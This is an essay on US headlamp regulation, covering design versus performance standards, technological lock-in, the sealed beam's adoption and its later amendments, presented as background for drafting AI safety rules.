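# Design standards and performance standards: the US sealed-beam headlamp and its relevance to AI safety rules

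## Kinds of safety rule, and what technological lock-in means

A safety rule can be a design standard, which specifies the device a maker must use, or a performance standard, which sets a result and lets the maker choose the device. The American headlamp rule was a long-lived design standard. From 1940, under an agreement among the states and the industry, American cars used the sealed beam, a headlamp whose lens, reflector and filament form one sealed unit that the owner replaces whole. The requirement became federal law in 1968, and regulators did not allow lamps with replaceable bulbs until 1983.

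Legislators who write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice, in a field where methods change far faster than headlamps did. If they name a kind of model or a particular test, they may hold developers to the techniques in use when they wrote the law. The risk depends on the kind of rule they write and on what develops around it.

### One headlamp requirement in four forms

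Suppose a government wants a car's lower beam to light the road well ahead without dazzling oncoming drivers. It could write this into law in at least four ways, shown here with made-up wording.

| Kind of rule | What it fixes | The headlamp requirement in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | What the product must be: its parts, dimensions, materials or architecture | Each car shall carry two round sealed-beam lamps, seven inches across, drawing at most 55 watts on the lower beam. |
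| Performance standard | A result in a test, by whatever method | The lower beam shall throw at least a stated amount of light on the road ahead, and at most a stated amount toward an oncoming driver's eyes. |
| Procedure standard | The steps a firm must carry out | The maker shall take one lamp from every batch, run it at 12.8 volts in a dark room, measure the beam at twenty fixed points and file the readings. |
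| Management-based rule | A duty to plan for a risk and to follow the plan | The maker shall study how its lamps could dazzle or fail, write a plan to prevent this, follow the plan and revise it every year. |

A new lamp that uses light-emitting diodes instead of a filament would fare differently under each rule. The design standard excludes it, however good its beam. The performance standard allows it if the light falls in the right places. The outcome under the procedure standard is less clear. That standard doesn't forbid diodes, and it requires the maker only to take a reading, not to get a good one. But engineers may learn little about a lamp that regulates its own current from a test designed around a filament at 12.8 volts, and the maker may then have to ask for a different test. The management-based rule allows the lamp based on the maker's own analysis, which is fine if the analysis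 is honest and competent.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work that they regulate. Management-based rules apply to planning, "technology-based" rules to the firm's actions, and performance standards to its output. Technology-based rules can require either equipment or steps. They are worth splitting into design standards for equipment and procedure standards for steps, because a firm can carry out a required test exactly as written and still sell the same product as before.

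Management-based rules also vary in strength. Since 1996, American meat and poultry plants have had to find the points in their process where they can control contamination, set their own limit for each point, monitor it, and keep records for inspectors. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is weaker because, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it, firms must plan how to use less of these chemicals but need not carry out the plan.

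The labels for these rules don't reliably show which kind is meant. According to the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter on safety regulation in high-hazard industries, some professionals call a rule "performance-based" when it only requires a management program. "Prescriptive", the usual word for design standards, is often used disapprovingly, but a rule that requires a written safety plan also prescribes an action.

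### How real rules mix the forms

Hardly any working rule is purely of one kind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes Standard 108, the lighting rule for American vehicles. The 2002 text (NHTSA, 2002) required every new car to carry a headlamp system from one of four families. The sealed-beam family alone had eight types, lettered A to H. A Type A system consisted of four lamps, two each of two specified models. A Type B system consisted of two lamps, drawing at most 70 watts on the upper beam and 60 on the lower. These are all design requirements, and so are the dimensions. The standard cited engineering drawings, but makers had to follow only the measurements marked "I", for interchangeability.

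The same pages also set performance requirements. Every type of lamp had to meet a table of light intensities at set angles from its axis. Such tables set minimum values in some directions so that the driver can see, and limits in others to protect everyone else from glare (Federal Register, 2022). Each lamp also had to pass a vibration test with no loose or broken parts visible to the naked eye.

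Sometimes a performance term loosens a design term. Take the integral-beam lamp, which is also a single unit but not one of the standard sealed-beam models. For cars that build up a beam from several such lamps, NHTSA set the light due from each lamp at a given test point by a formula:

required value per lamp = 2 × (value in the table) ÷ (number of lamps forming the beam)

Each lamp must meet the full value in the table if there are two lamps, and half that value if there are four. The number of lamps can therefore vary, but the required total remains that of the traditional pair. A few lines later, the rule again specifies design. If each lamp has a single light source, the lower beam must come from the outermost lamps, or from the uppermost if the lamps sit one above another.

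Performance terms can also reflect the device their drafters had in mind. The vibration test excused broken filaments, an exception that makes sense only for lamps that have them. That exception is harmless, but *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) relays a warning that regulators can write a performance specification so narrowly that only one design of machine can meet it. The paper treats design and performance as two ends of a spectrum, with most rules somewhere between. In its example of American passenger trains, a design term requires the cars to have a structure in which certain portions absorb the force of a crash, and a performance term, the crash test, sets how much force those portions must absorb.

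Rules that set results can also differ in precision. Coglianese and Nash compare two rules for plants beside a railway line. One requires that the plants not become a fire hazard or block the view, and the other requires that they stay at least three feet from the track. The looser rule leaves more to the judgment of both the railway and the inspector, and some firms dislike that enough to prefer detailed orders. A headlamp rule that banned "dazzling" light without giving any test points would raise the same difficulty.

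### Choosing among the forms

Coglianese and Lazer first imagine regulators who could research, write and enforce rules at no cost. Any kind of rule would work for them, because they could issue an endlessly detailed design standard and amend it whenever technology changed. Real regulators have limited budgets and know less than the firms do, so the choice of rule depends on whether the government can measure the result at reasonable cost and whether the regulated firms are alike.

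A performance standard is workable where the result is easy to measure, and it will generally cost less than a design standard because each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply. A design standard is workable where firms are alike, since one good solution fits them all. If the result is hard to measure and the firms differ, neither will work well, and the case for a management-based rule is strongest. Coglianese and Lazer add that, for such a rule to work, the regulator must be able to make firms plan seriously and act on their plans. Otherwise, costly plans will probably go unused.

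In this scheme, firms are "alike" only if most of them work in similar ways at a given moment and their technology stays much the same over the years. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design*, on Coglianese's later work, keeps both conditions, describing prescriptive rules as suited to risks that firms share and that are relatively stable. A regulator can check the first condition by visiting factories but has to predict the second. It seems either kind of rule would have worked for headlamps in 1940, because a laboratory could measure a beam and every maker used a glowing filament. A design standard was a reasonable choice on those facts, and would remain so as long as nobody found a better lamp.

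The scheme is based on reasoning about costs, and there was little evidence for it when it appeared. Coglianese and Nash, reporting on a workshop of regulators and scholars, looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none.

### How a technology becomes locked in

Technological lock-in occurs when a technology stays in use because switching is costly or forbidden, even if a better one exists. Economists first developed the idea for markets where no law required anyone to use a particular technology.

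The basic model comes from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for users, and each improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. Half the users initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value them the other way around. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everybody. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses the technology worth more to them at that moment.

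At first people choose whichever they prefer, and the lead shifts back and forth. But a user who prefers B will switch to A once 8 + (adoptions of A)/10 exceeds 10 + (adoptions of B)/10, which happens when A is more than 20 adoptions ahead. From then on everyone picks A, so its lead keeps growing. The same happens with B if it gets more than 20 ahead. One of them is certain to get that far ahead eventually, after about 400 adoptions on average with these numbers. Which one does so depends only on the order in which users arrive.

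In this version neither technology is better for everybody. In a variant where the worse one wins, A starts out worth 10 to every user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. B would be the better choice for everyone once it had passed 30 adoptions, but the first user takes A, and so does everyone after. When A has 90 users it is worth 19, while B would be worth 31 if those people had chosen it. But nobody has used B, so the next user compares 19 with 4, and a subsidy would have to exceed 15 to change that user's mind. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, makes the point with an island where drivers have settled on one side of the road. A small payment to individual drivers will not move them to the other side.

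David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced such a process in the history of the typewriter keyboard. The QWERTY layout emerged from attempts to stop the type bars of an early machine from jamming. Newer machines had largely solved that problem by the 1890s, but by then typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which led more typists to learn the same layout. David names three ingredients of this process: parts that must match each other, costs that fall as a system spreads, and investment that is hard to reverse. He also notes that manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists, because changing a keyboard cost less than retraining a typist.

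Headlamps depend on matching parts. The 2002 text of Standard 108 describes a mounting ring that holds the sealed unit, and an aiming ring that connects pads on the unit with the adapter of the tool mechanics use to aim it. A lamp of another shape may need new rings and a new adapter, and shops that sell replacements need to stock the new lamp. These changes add to the cost of the new lamp without making the old one any better.

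Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with an inferior technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose critique Puffert summarizes, argue that people who can foresee a better outcome have reason to bring it about. For example, the owner of technology B could sell it below cost to early users and earn the money back later. They also found that the experiments behind the rival Dvorak keyboard's reputation were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert replies that in the typical cases nobody could foresee which technology would turn out best. Both points seem right, and suggest that lock-in is strongest where no one has both the knowledge and the means to promote the better technology.

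### What a legal requirement adds

In David's story the keyboard makers were "free to choose", so anyone could build a Dvorak machine and try to sell it. A legal design standard takes that freedom away, because a new design needs permission before the first sale. The owner of a better lamp cannot sell it at a loss to win early users or start with a few expensive cars, so the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is unavailable. In the numerical example, no subsidy is large enough, because B cannot be sold. A forbidden lamp also doesn't improve through use in the country that forbids it, and the regulator who must decide on it has no local record of how it performs on the road. The National Academies observe that, unless they are waived or revoked, such rules give firms little flexibility even when better means become available.

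Law and investment can also reinforce each other. If a lamp factory exists because of a rule, its owner has a reason to defend the rule. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that industrial economies became tied to fossil fuels because technologies and institutions developed together.

One advantage of legal lock-in over market lock-in, though, is that it can end more abruptly if someone has the power to change the rule and uses it. No single driver on Arthur's island can change the side of the road everyone drives on, but a government can move everyone on the same morning. Matching parts may also be worth having, since a motorist can buy the right lamp in any town. An assessment of the standard should count this benefit as well as any better lamps the rule keeps out. Evidence from other industries is needed to show how design standards affect the search for better devices.

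The name of a rule settles little of this, so it helps to put the same four questions to each one:

- What does the rule fix? A lamp's diameter, its light at a test point and the way a laboratory measures that light are different things to hold still, and a single rule may fix all of them.
- Who can change it? It may be the agency that wrote it, a legislature, a private standards committee or several governments that must agree, and an outsider with a new design may or may not have a right to ask.
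- How long does a change take, compared with the time in which the technology itself moves on?
- What investment builds up around the rule? Factories, tools, stocks of spare parts and trained people all raise the cost of a change, and some of their owners will oppose it.

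## How the sealed beam became the only permitted headlamp, 1937 to 1968

American states regulated headlamps for more than twenty years before they settled on a single design. Their first concern was glare. Members of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which writes technical standards for vehicles, raised it in 1914, according to NHTSA's 2001 notice *Glare from Headlamps and other Front Mounted Lamps*. Dubuque, drawing on old newspapers in *The Sealed-beam Headlight and North American Citroëns*, reports that Massachusetts had a headlamp law by 1915 and that several other states passed anti-glare laws that year. The states wrote these laws separately, and some conflicted. Drivers apparently received citations just for crossing a state line, and manufacturers designed some parts to satisfy a single state, which made spares harder to interchange.

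Some states judged headlamps by how they performed, so their rules seem to have been close to performance standards. In 1922 the Illuminating Engineering Society, a body of lighting engineers, revised its specifications for laboratory tests of headlamps. By then laboratories had run many such tests for various states, and Massachusetts had adopted a test that went further than the society's in some respects, with good results.

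A test of a new lamp is weak evidence of how the same lamp will perform five years later. Carlson reported in *Motor-Vehicle Headlighting*, a circular from the federal Bureau of Standards, that few "antiglare" devices were really effective, and that the most practical remedy for glare was for makers and dealers to adjust the lamps properly on new cars and for owners to keep them adjusted.

*Before Sealed Beam Headlights* (2016), by a supplier of old truck parts, describes a 1930s lamp as having a separate lens, a socket with a replaceable bulb, and a silver-plated reflector that tarnished. The light therefore grew dimmer over the years. Broken parts could be hard to replace, because there were so many kinds of lens, reflector and bulb that local service stations often did not stock the one a driver needed. According to NHTSA's notice, the states wanted a standard lamp because of this difficulty.

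Deaths at night were also rising. *Sealed Beam Case*, Meese's history of the lamp's development, puts the night-time share of car deaths at 35 percent in 1920 and 56 percent in 1933, although only 20 percent of driving took place at night. In 1933, then, a mile driven at night was about five times as deadly as one driven by day. Poor headlamps were only one possible cause, and highway engineers also wanted better street lighting, but the figures help explain why officials looked for a lamp that did not depend on its owner's care.

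### Inside the sealed beam

*Auto Headlight Glass* (Steinberg, 1978), a guide for forensic scientists, describes how factories made the lamp. A glassmaker pressed a lens and a reflector out of borosilicate glass. A lamp maker coated the reflector with aluminum, inserted the filaments, joined the lens to the reflector, filled the lamp with gas and sealed it. The seal kept out the air and damp that had tarnished earlier reflectors.

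Sealing the lamp also fixed the position of the filaments, and the shape of the beam depends on that position. An engineer at General Electric, whose laboratory did most to develop the lamp, explained the optics in the company's journal, the General Electric Review (1958). A filament at the focal point of a parabolic reflector sends light straight ahead, for the upper beam. A second filament just above that point sends light slightly downward, for the lower beam. Small prisms on the inside of the lens then bend the light toward the parts of the road where the driver needs it.

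The lower beam had to be directed precisely. Its brightest part belonged just below the horizon and a little to the right, in the driver's own lane, while an oncoming driver's eyes were just above the horizon and to the left. For the other driver's comfort, each lamp was supposed to direct no more than 1,000 candlepower at those eyes. With 75,000 candlepower on the road ahead, the upper beam let a driver see a man in black clothing at 260 feet, slightly more than the 243 feet a car needed to stop from 50 miles an hour. In an older lamp, a replacement bulb that sat slightly out of place could dazzle other people or leave the driver unable to see as far as the car needed to stop. In a sealed beam, the factory fixed the filaments permanently in position.

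Replacement became simpler too. Each new unit included a new lens, and on most cars the owner could install it with a screwdriver, as Classic Cars Today Online notes. Since the same unit fitted nearly every make, a garage could stock one type of lamp for most of its customers. Steinberg also relays a claim that the lamps were reliable, with fewer than 0.5 percent failing in their first year of normal service.

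Bad aim remained a problem with the new lamp. Mechanics had to point it by judging a patch of light on a wall or screen, until engineers in the 1950s added three pads to the face of the lens so that a simple aiming tool could rest against them. The lamp also had a new weakness on gravel, which covered many rural roads. A stone that cracked the glass burned out the whole lamp at once, according to *Sealed Beam Headlights* (2013), by the same parts supplier.

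The standard fixed the outside of the lamp more firmly than the inside. According to *Before Sealed Beam Headlights*, the units on General Motors (GM) trucks from 1940 looked like the later sealed beam but had a small two-filament bulb inside. The all-in-one version arrived around 1954, and the two were interchangeable on most vehicles built from 1941 onward. In 1955 makers raised the wattage of the lower beam by 15 percent and the upper beam by 25 percent, and added shielding against glare, Dubuque reports. Engineers could therefore improve the lamp as long as it still fitted the same opening and worked with the same car, but the standard did not allow a lamp of another shape or one with a bulb the owner could change.

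### Who agreed to the lamp, and when

Accounts differ on who invented the sealed beam and who made it the standard. Cleveland Historical's *Sealed Beam lamp promotion* credits Val Roper and a team of engineers at Nela Park, the General Electric (GE) lighting laboratory near Cleveland, and dates the invention to 1936–37. Foster (2020), in *Q&A 2020 No. 1*, a column for collectors of old cars, also places the work at Nela Park but names the GE engineer William Enfield, the Chrysler engineer Carl Breer and the former carmaker C. Harold Wills. These people may have worked on different parts of a joint effort.

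The date of the states' agreement to adopt and standardize the lamp is uncertain. NHTSA's notice dates it to "circa 1937". Dubuque puts it in 1939, when the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators voted for a sealed beam seven inches across. State officials had formed the association in 1933 to make vehicle and licensing rules more uniform. The General Electric Review also gives 1939 as the year the system was introduced. The lamp first appeared on cars of the 1940 model year.

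All of these dates can be right if the states accepted the idea around 1937, while GE was finishing the lamp, and approved the exact unit two years later. A late decision would explain why most manufacturers had no time for a major redesign before the 1940 models, and why Chevrolet and GMC reshaped the metal edge of the 1939 lamp housing to fit the new unit. The safer date for the formal decision is 1939, because NHTSA gave only an approximate year and was writing more than sixty years later.

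Foster credits another body, the American Association of State Highway Officials, with leading the work on the standard, and says the Automobile Manufacturers Association later coordinated the matter. Road & Track (2022) says American carmakers agreed on the lamp. Dubuque's account allows most of these groups a role, because the motor vehicle administrators met regularly with state regulators, lighting companies, carmakers, safety organizations and the SAE. It is also more plausible that the deciding vote came from vehicle officials than from highway officials.

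### How an agreement bound the carmakers

In 1940 the federal government had no general program for regulating cars, and it did not make the sealed beam compulsory, though popular accounts often say it did. According to Foster, the states were responsible for all car legislation before the federal Safety Act of 1966. The only exception was a set of Interstate Commerce Commission lighting rules for motor freight.

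Dubuque looked for state laws that resulted immediately from the vote and found none. Some states did write the sealed beam into law, but only over several years. In the meantime, the lamp spread through what Dubuque calls a "murky industry-wide consensus". Dubuque repeats reports that every new car sold in America had the lamp in the 1940 model year, but Foster lists a few exceptions. Willys waited until 1941 and Crosley until 1948, while Graham, Hupp and Bantam never adopted it. These exceptions suggest that no binding national rule was in force.

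Large carmakers probably kept to the sealed beam because they wanted to sell the same car in every state. State officials could refuse a lamp, and after 1939 they had a design they had all helped choose. A carmaker that preferred another design would have had to persuade each state separately and build a second front end for any state that refused. Manufacturers faced that expense in 1957, when a few states were slow to accept a new system of four smaller sealed beams.

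Written specifications gradually made the arrangement more rigid. SAE International's *Sealed Beam Headlamp* (1960) set a standard for the lamp's working parts but not its decorative trim. The revision, SAE International's *Sealed Beam Headlamp* (1964), incorporated vibration and corrosion tests from another SAE standard. SAE standards are not binding by themselves, but a state can make them law by citing them, and in this way a private committee supplied much of the technical content of public law. Letters in the file of the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *MVD 5* (1968), a set of motor vehicle rules, show that officials asked the state's attorney general for permission to use SAE standards as an authoritative reference and obtained consent to incorporate them.

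The French carmaker Citroën would have preferred other lamps, but it ordered special housings for its DS model that would accept the American sealed beam. The cars left France without headlamps, and workers fitted the sealed beams after the cars arrived in the United States. Enforcement was imperfect. Dubuque found that a few of Citroën's smaller 2CVs, including one from 1965, reached American buyers with European lamps still in place.

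Canada had the same lamp without the legal requirement. Sealed beams appeared on Canadian cars in 1940 because American manufacturers sold nearly identical vehicles in both countries. Citroën also fitted them to its first Canadian DS cars, for convenience. By 1968 it had switched the Canadian DS to European lighting, which it could not lawfully do in the United States. In 1971 it went back to sealed beams, apparently to build one version for both markets. Market pressure alone was therefore enough to spread the sealed beam to Canada and to bring Citroën back to it, but companies could still choose a different lamp there.

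### The federal standard of 1968

Standard 108 turned this mixture of state law and industry custom into a national requirement. New cars now had to have either two round sealed beams seven inches across or four round ones of 5¾ inches. NHTSA says the standard "essentially adopted" the performance levels already in the SAE's specifications, and Dubuque also describes the first version as a copy of what had become normal.

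The standard required makers to mount headlamps between 24 and 54 inches from the ground, and copied the upper limit from existing state laws and industry standards. That limit was so high that it hardly constrained an ordinary car, but this did little harm in 1968, when light trucks made up only 10 percent of light vehicle sales. The standard also set no requirements for the beam between the test points, because NHTSA assumed that a headlamp's optics made further points unnecessary.

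The 1968 standard already contained a performance standard for the beam, but it also contained a design standard that excluded other lamps by specifying the sealed unit and its two permitted arrangements. Canada's vehicle lighting standard, which appeared in 1971 and was also numbered 108, resembled the American one but did not require sealed beams. The American requirement was therefore a choice, and a government that wanted safe headlamps could have chosen differently around that time.

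Federal control also changed who could approve a new type of headlamp. Before 1968, a maker needed the support of the motor vehicle administrators and then the consent of the states, and could start selling in the states that agreed first. After that, a lamp that did not meet the federal standard could not legally be sold on new cars anywhere in the country until federal regulators amended the standard. The states remained responsible for cars already on the road, including any inspection of a headlamp's aim and condition.

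### The companies that made the lamps

By 1976 only four companies made sealed-beam car headlamps in the United States, according to *The Development and Structure of the U.S. Electric Lamp Industry*, a Federal Trade Commission staff report (Rogers, 1980). GE, GM and Studebaker Worthington had two plants each, and Westinghouse had one. Manufacturers shipped 92.4 million sealed beams in 1974 for $81.8 million, or about 89 cents a lamp.

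Steinberg's estimates, based on data through 1974, split the market into lamps for new cars and replacement lamps. Guide was GM's lamp division, and Studebaker Worthington owned Tung-Sol.

| Lamp maker or distributor | Share of lamps on new cars | Share of replacement lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | 50% | 15–18% |
| General Electric | 20% | 40% |
| Tung-Sol | 20% | 20% |
| Westinghouse | 10% | 20% |
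| Atlas | About 0% | 4–5% |

GM, the largest carmaker, fitted its own Guide lamps to all its cars, which also made it the largest producer of lamps for new cars. Replacement buyers had more choice, because any company's lamp of the right type would fit. For example, some British cars came with sealed beams from the British firm Lucas, which were expensive, so owners frequently replaced them with American ones.

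GE was already strong before the sealed beam. It held about 57 percent of the American electric lamp market in 1941, and it licensed its patents to Westinghouse and several smaller firms on terms that limited how much each could produce. The government brought an antitrust case that year, and GE ended the licensing system in 1944 and 1945. A court ruled against the company in 1949. According to Rogers, the remedies included free licenses for existing lamp patents and licenses for lampmaking machinery at a reasonable royalty. Time's *Government Lights Out* reported that the judge also ordered GE and six other defendants, including Tung-Sol, to share future patents, but refused to make GE give up half its lamp plants.

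More than twenty years later there were still only four makers of sealed beams. The headlamp requirement may have contributed, since a single product that sells in the tens of millions favors large factories. But Rogers also found only three makers of photographic lamps, to which the headlamp rule didn't apply, and attributed the whole lamp industry's concentration mainly to economies of scale and customers' preference for the big brands. GTE Sylvania, one of the three largest lamp manufacturers in the country, had the skills to make sealed beams but chose not to, though it made most other kinds of lamp, including small bulbs for cars.

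## How other headlamps were admitted, 1957 to 1997

### Four lamps, one state at a time

The first change to the 1940 arrangement kept the sealed beam but allowed a car to carry four lamps 5¾ inches across, two on each side, instead of two lamps seven inches across. Car and lamp makers developed the system with the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members had voted for the seven-inch lamp in 1939. Cleveland Historical credits the invention of the four-lamp system to George Meese of GE's Nela Park laboratory.

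The four-lamp system solved an optical problem in the seven-inch lamp, whose lower-beam filament sat slightly off the reflector's focal point. Each beam now had a reflector with its main filament exactly at the focal point. According to the manufacturers' description, quoted in the Maine Attorney General's *Dual Headlights* (1956), the lower beam would draw 100 watts instead of 80 and the upper beam 150 instead of 100, but the maximum brightness would stay at 75,000 candlepower. Lamps of the same type would be interchangeable, whoever made them.

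State laws were an obstacle because their drafters had assumed that cars would have two headlamps. Maine, for example, required "a pair of lamps", one on each side. In October 1956 Maine's secretary of state asked whether the new system was legal, and the deputy attorney general replied that it was. The deputy read "pair" to mean a system with matching parts on each side of the car, however many lenses each part had. The deputy also noted that a narrow reading of the law could outlaw the ordinary sealed beam, which combined two functions in one lamp.

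Maine could therefore accept the new lamps without passing a new law, but some states had to rewrite their laws. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 639* (1956) required "at least two headlamps", of a type that a state official had approved. The West Virginia Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 308* (1957) adopted similar wording and took effect the day it passed.

*Q&A with Kit Foster* (Foster, 2015) lists 15 states that at first prohibited more than two headlamps, including Virginia and West Virginia. It cites a *Motor Trend* report that the number had already fallen to eight by October 1956. Accounts disagree about which states kept the prohibition longest. Hagerty's *These 5 cars had quad headlights before they were in vogue* names South Dakota and Tennessee, where buyers of a new 1957 Mercury had to accept two lamps until the legislatures acted, but neither state is on Foster's list.

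Carmakers responded in different ways when only some states allowed four headlamps, according to Foster's *curbside face off all the 1957 cars with alternate front ends* at Curbside Classic. Chrysler designed its fenders to take either one large lamp or two small ones on each side with a change of trim. It also made a second grille for a version of its expensive Imperial that probably sold no more than a few hundred cars. Dodge and Plymouth mounted a parking light beside each seven-inch headlamp to make their cars look as if they had four headlamps. General Motors kept two headlamps on nearly all its 1957 models and changed to four in 1958, when they were legal in all 48 states. One of Foster's readers suspected GM of lobbying states to wait until its wider 1958 bodies were ready, but had found no evidence, and Foster was skeptical.

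The process was expensive for carmakers but fairly quick. Drivers in most states could buy the new lamps while the remaining legislatures were still deciding.

### The 1966 Act and the rectangular lamp

When Standard 108 took effect in 1968, it permitted only the two-lamp and four-lamp systems. The law behind it, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, seemed to call for a different kind of rule. The Act defined a safety standard as a minimum standard for the *performance* of vehicles or their equipment, and required each standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and provide objective criteria.

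In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1975), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit quoted the committee reports that explained this choice. The Senate committee compared the planned standards to a building code that states how much load a wall must carry and lets the builder choose the materials. It expected manufacturers to compete to find devices that met or exceeded the standard, and didn't expect such rules to stifle innovation. The House report said the cabinet secretary in charge was "not to become directly involved in questions of design."

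Standard 108 left room for extra lamps. The case *Chrysler Corp. v. Tofany* concerned the Super Lite, a supplementary light on some of Chrysler's 1969 cars. The head of the federal safety agency had written that the standard did not prohibit the Super Lite, because it did not appear to impair the required lamps. He added that individual states might still restrict it. A maker could therefore add a new device alongside the sealed beams, but had to ask for an amendment to the standard to replace them.

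In late 1972, General Motors asked NHTSA to allow rectangular headlamps and described one measuring about 6½ by 4 inches. It also suggested that the agency drop all its requirements on headlamp dimensions.

NHTSA published a proposal in June 1973 that accepted much of GM's argument. The agency had no evidence that a round lamp was better than a rectangular one with the same light output. European carmakers had used rectangular lamps in various sizes for ten years, and some foreign companies had redesigned the fronts of their cars to fit round lamps for American buyers. But NHTSA worried that if lamps came in many shapes and sizes, a driver who urgently needed a new one would have trouble finding it. It therefore rejected GM's broader suggestion and proposed to allow just one rectangular size, the one GM had described, and only in four-lamp systems.

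The final rule came out on November 30, 1973, a little over a year after GM's petition. It added a condition that was not in the proposal, limiting the option to vehicles built between January 1, 1974 and September 1, 1976. NHTSA called this an interim decision. It hoped the world's carmakers would agree on one set of dimensions, and planned to decide in late 1975 whether to keep GM's size, adopt another or withdraw the option. Companies that used the new lamp before then did so at their own risk, because NHTSA would not treat the cost of retooling as a material factor in its decision. It also would not consider petitions for other sizes or arrangements before the option expired.

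An expiry date like this one can help a regulator avoid technological lock-in. GM was about to invest in factories and tools for its own lamp, and NHTSA announced in advance that this investment would not count in favor of GM's dimensions. But the date also made the option much less useful to any company that had not yet designed a lamp. Because NHTSA refused to hear other petitions, the trial could provide experience on American roads with only one size of lamp.

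### Chrysler v. Department of Transportation

Chrysler wanted the option of using rectangular lamps but objected to the single size and the deadline. In December 1973 it asked NHTSA to reconsider. The agency refused in April 1974, so Chrysler took the matter to the Sixth Circuit, which ruled for the government on May 7, 1975.

Chrysler's main argument about size was that NHTSA had imposed a design restriction under a law that authorized performance standards. The judges agreed that Congress had preferred performance standards, both to encourage competition on safety and to prevent cars from all looking alike, and that allowing only one size of rectangular lamp was "in a sense a design restriction". They still upheld the restriction, reasoning that "uniformity of headlamp size is an element of headlamp performance."

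They reasoned that if headlamps came in many sizes, shops couldn't afford to stock the less popular ones, and some drivers would go on driving with a lamp out because they couldn't get a replacement quickly. Even the smallest shop could carry every lamp if there were only a few basic types. On this view, a headlamp system's performance depends partly on how soon its owner can replace a failed lamp.

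Chrysler answered that the same logic would let NHTSA prescribe a standard shape for every part of a car. The court replied that few parts are like headlamps. Most other failures either create no serious danger or are so obviously dangerous that the driver stops, but a driver who loses one headlamp often keeps going, even though the road ahead may be much darker. The judges said their analysis would not necessarily apply to other parts, and admitted that even for headlamps there was "room for doubt".

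The spare-parts argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many types are too many. Before the 1973 amendment, a shop needed three sealed beams to serve every new car: the seven-inch lamp and two versions of the 5¾-inch lamp, one with a single filament and one with two. GM's rectangular system added another two. By late 1983 there were six standard types, so NHTSA had allowed the number to double in ten years. The court found ample support for the general worry about supply but did not identify a number of types at which supply would break down.

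Much of the justification for fixing the lamp's size also depended on another design requirement in Standard 108, that the lamp be sealed. Drivers needed to find a whole lamp of the right shape only because of that requirement. With replaceable bulbs, a shop could have stocked one bulb for headlamps of many shapes. Chrysler had not challenged the sealed construction, and the court had no reason to question it.

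The court also weakened its reasoning by treating lamp size mainly as a matter of styling. It called the idea of safety-related competition "meaningless in this context" and noted that Americans had enjoyed a wide variety of car designs despite standard headlamps. Ten years later, GM told NHTSA that the height of a lamp affected both the quality of its beam and the car's fuel consumption. If GM was right, fixing the size also limited competition on beam quality and fuel consumption, which mattered more than appearance.

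The court asked whether NHTSA had considered the relevant factors and avoided a clear error of judgment, which is an easier test to pass than whether it had chosen the best rule. Still, the decision showed that a law calling for performance standards may not keep a regulator from writing design standards. Almost any requirement for uniform parts makes repairs easier, so a court that counts ease of repair as performance will have to find some other way to limit such requirements. In this case the judges relied on their view that headlamps were unusual.

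Chrysler also lost its challenge to the deadline. It said it could not finish its engineering and retooling before the option expired, and estimated that it would be two to four model years behind GM. The judges reasoned that an agency that could revoke a rule could also announce an end date in advance, and that a trial period served safety. The court was "not unsympathetic", but noted that GM had spent money on a lamp that NHTSA might have rejected. It added that uncertainty about the option's future hurt all carmakers equally. This last point is less convincing, because GM could begin production at once and use the lamp for most of the 32 months, while a company starting from nothing might have had no time to use it.

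Rectangular lamps remained permitted after the 1976 date and were still among the standard types in 1983. The rule also left some details open. In May 1975 NHTSA told Stanley Electric, a lamp maker, that the standard did not prohibit rectangular lamps with metal backs.

### Halogen light and Ford's petition

The next change was to the light source inside the sealed unit. A halogen lamp contains a gas that returns evaporated tungsten to the filament, so the filament can burn hotter without blackening the glass. Ehrhardt (1979), in *Halogen Sealed Beam Headlamps*, reported that recent amendments to Standard 108 had opened new markets for these lamps and that they were available on many 1979 models. According to the Chrysler 300 Club's *Original Headlamp Styles for Chrysler 300 Letter Cars*, halogen headlamps appeared in Europe in 1962 and became legal in the United States in 1978.

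American halogen headlamps remained sealed beams, with standard outer dimensions and a limit on beam intensity. Manufacturers could still change a good deal within those limits. In 1980, Ford introduced a halogen headlamp made almost entirely of plastic, which reduced vehicle weight by an average of three pounds, according to *Headlamps & Taillights*, a history of the company's lighting.

Ford also wanted to change the outside of the lamp. Fuel economy regulations had given carmakers a reason to reduce air resistance, but standard lamps limited how smoothly designers could shape the front of a car. Junkyard Mob's *Early Headlights* dates Ford's petition to 1981, which fits NHTSA's docket number, 81-11. Ford asked for headlamps of variable size with replaceable bulbs and hard plastic lenses. Automotive Industries' *Aerodynamic Headlamps. Beam into New Car Programs* reports that Chrysler also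 petitioned and that the new lamps could save more than 22 million gallons of gasoline a year.

NHTSA amended the standard on June 2, 1983, about two years after Ford's request. For the first time since 1968, a carmaker could sell a new car in the United States without sealed beams. Ford put flush headlamps on the 1984 Lincoln Mark VII.

### From a fixed lamp to a fixed bulb

The 1983 amendment removed the federal limits on the shape and size of these new headlamps but added limits on the bulb. NHTSA explained in the Federal Register (1995) that it adopted standard bulb dimensions so that lamps would perform consistently and owners could easily find replacements. This reasoning applied the spare-parts argument of 1973 to a smaller part. It also suited the problem better, because designers could now shape the lens and reflector freely while shops stocked the part that usually burned out.

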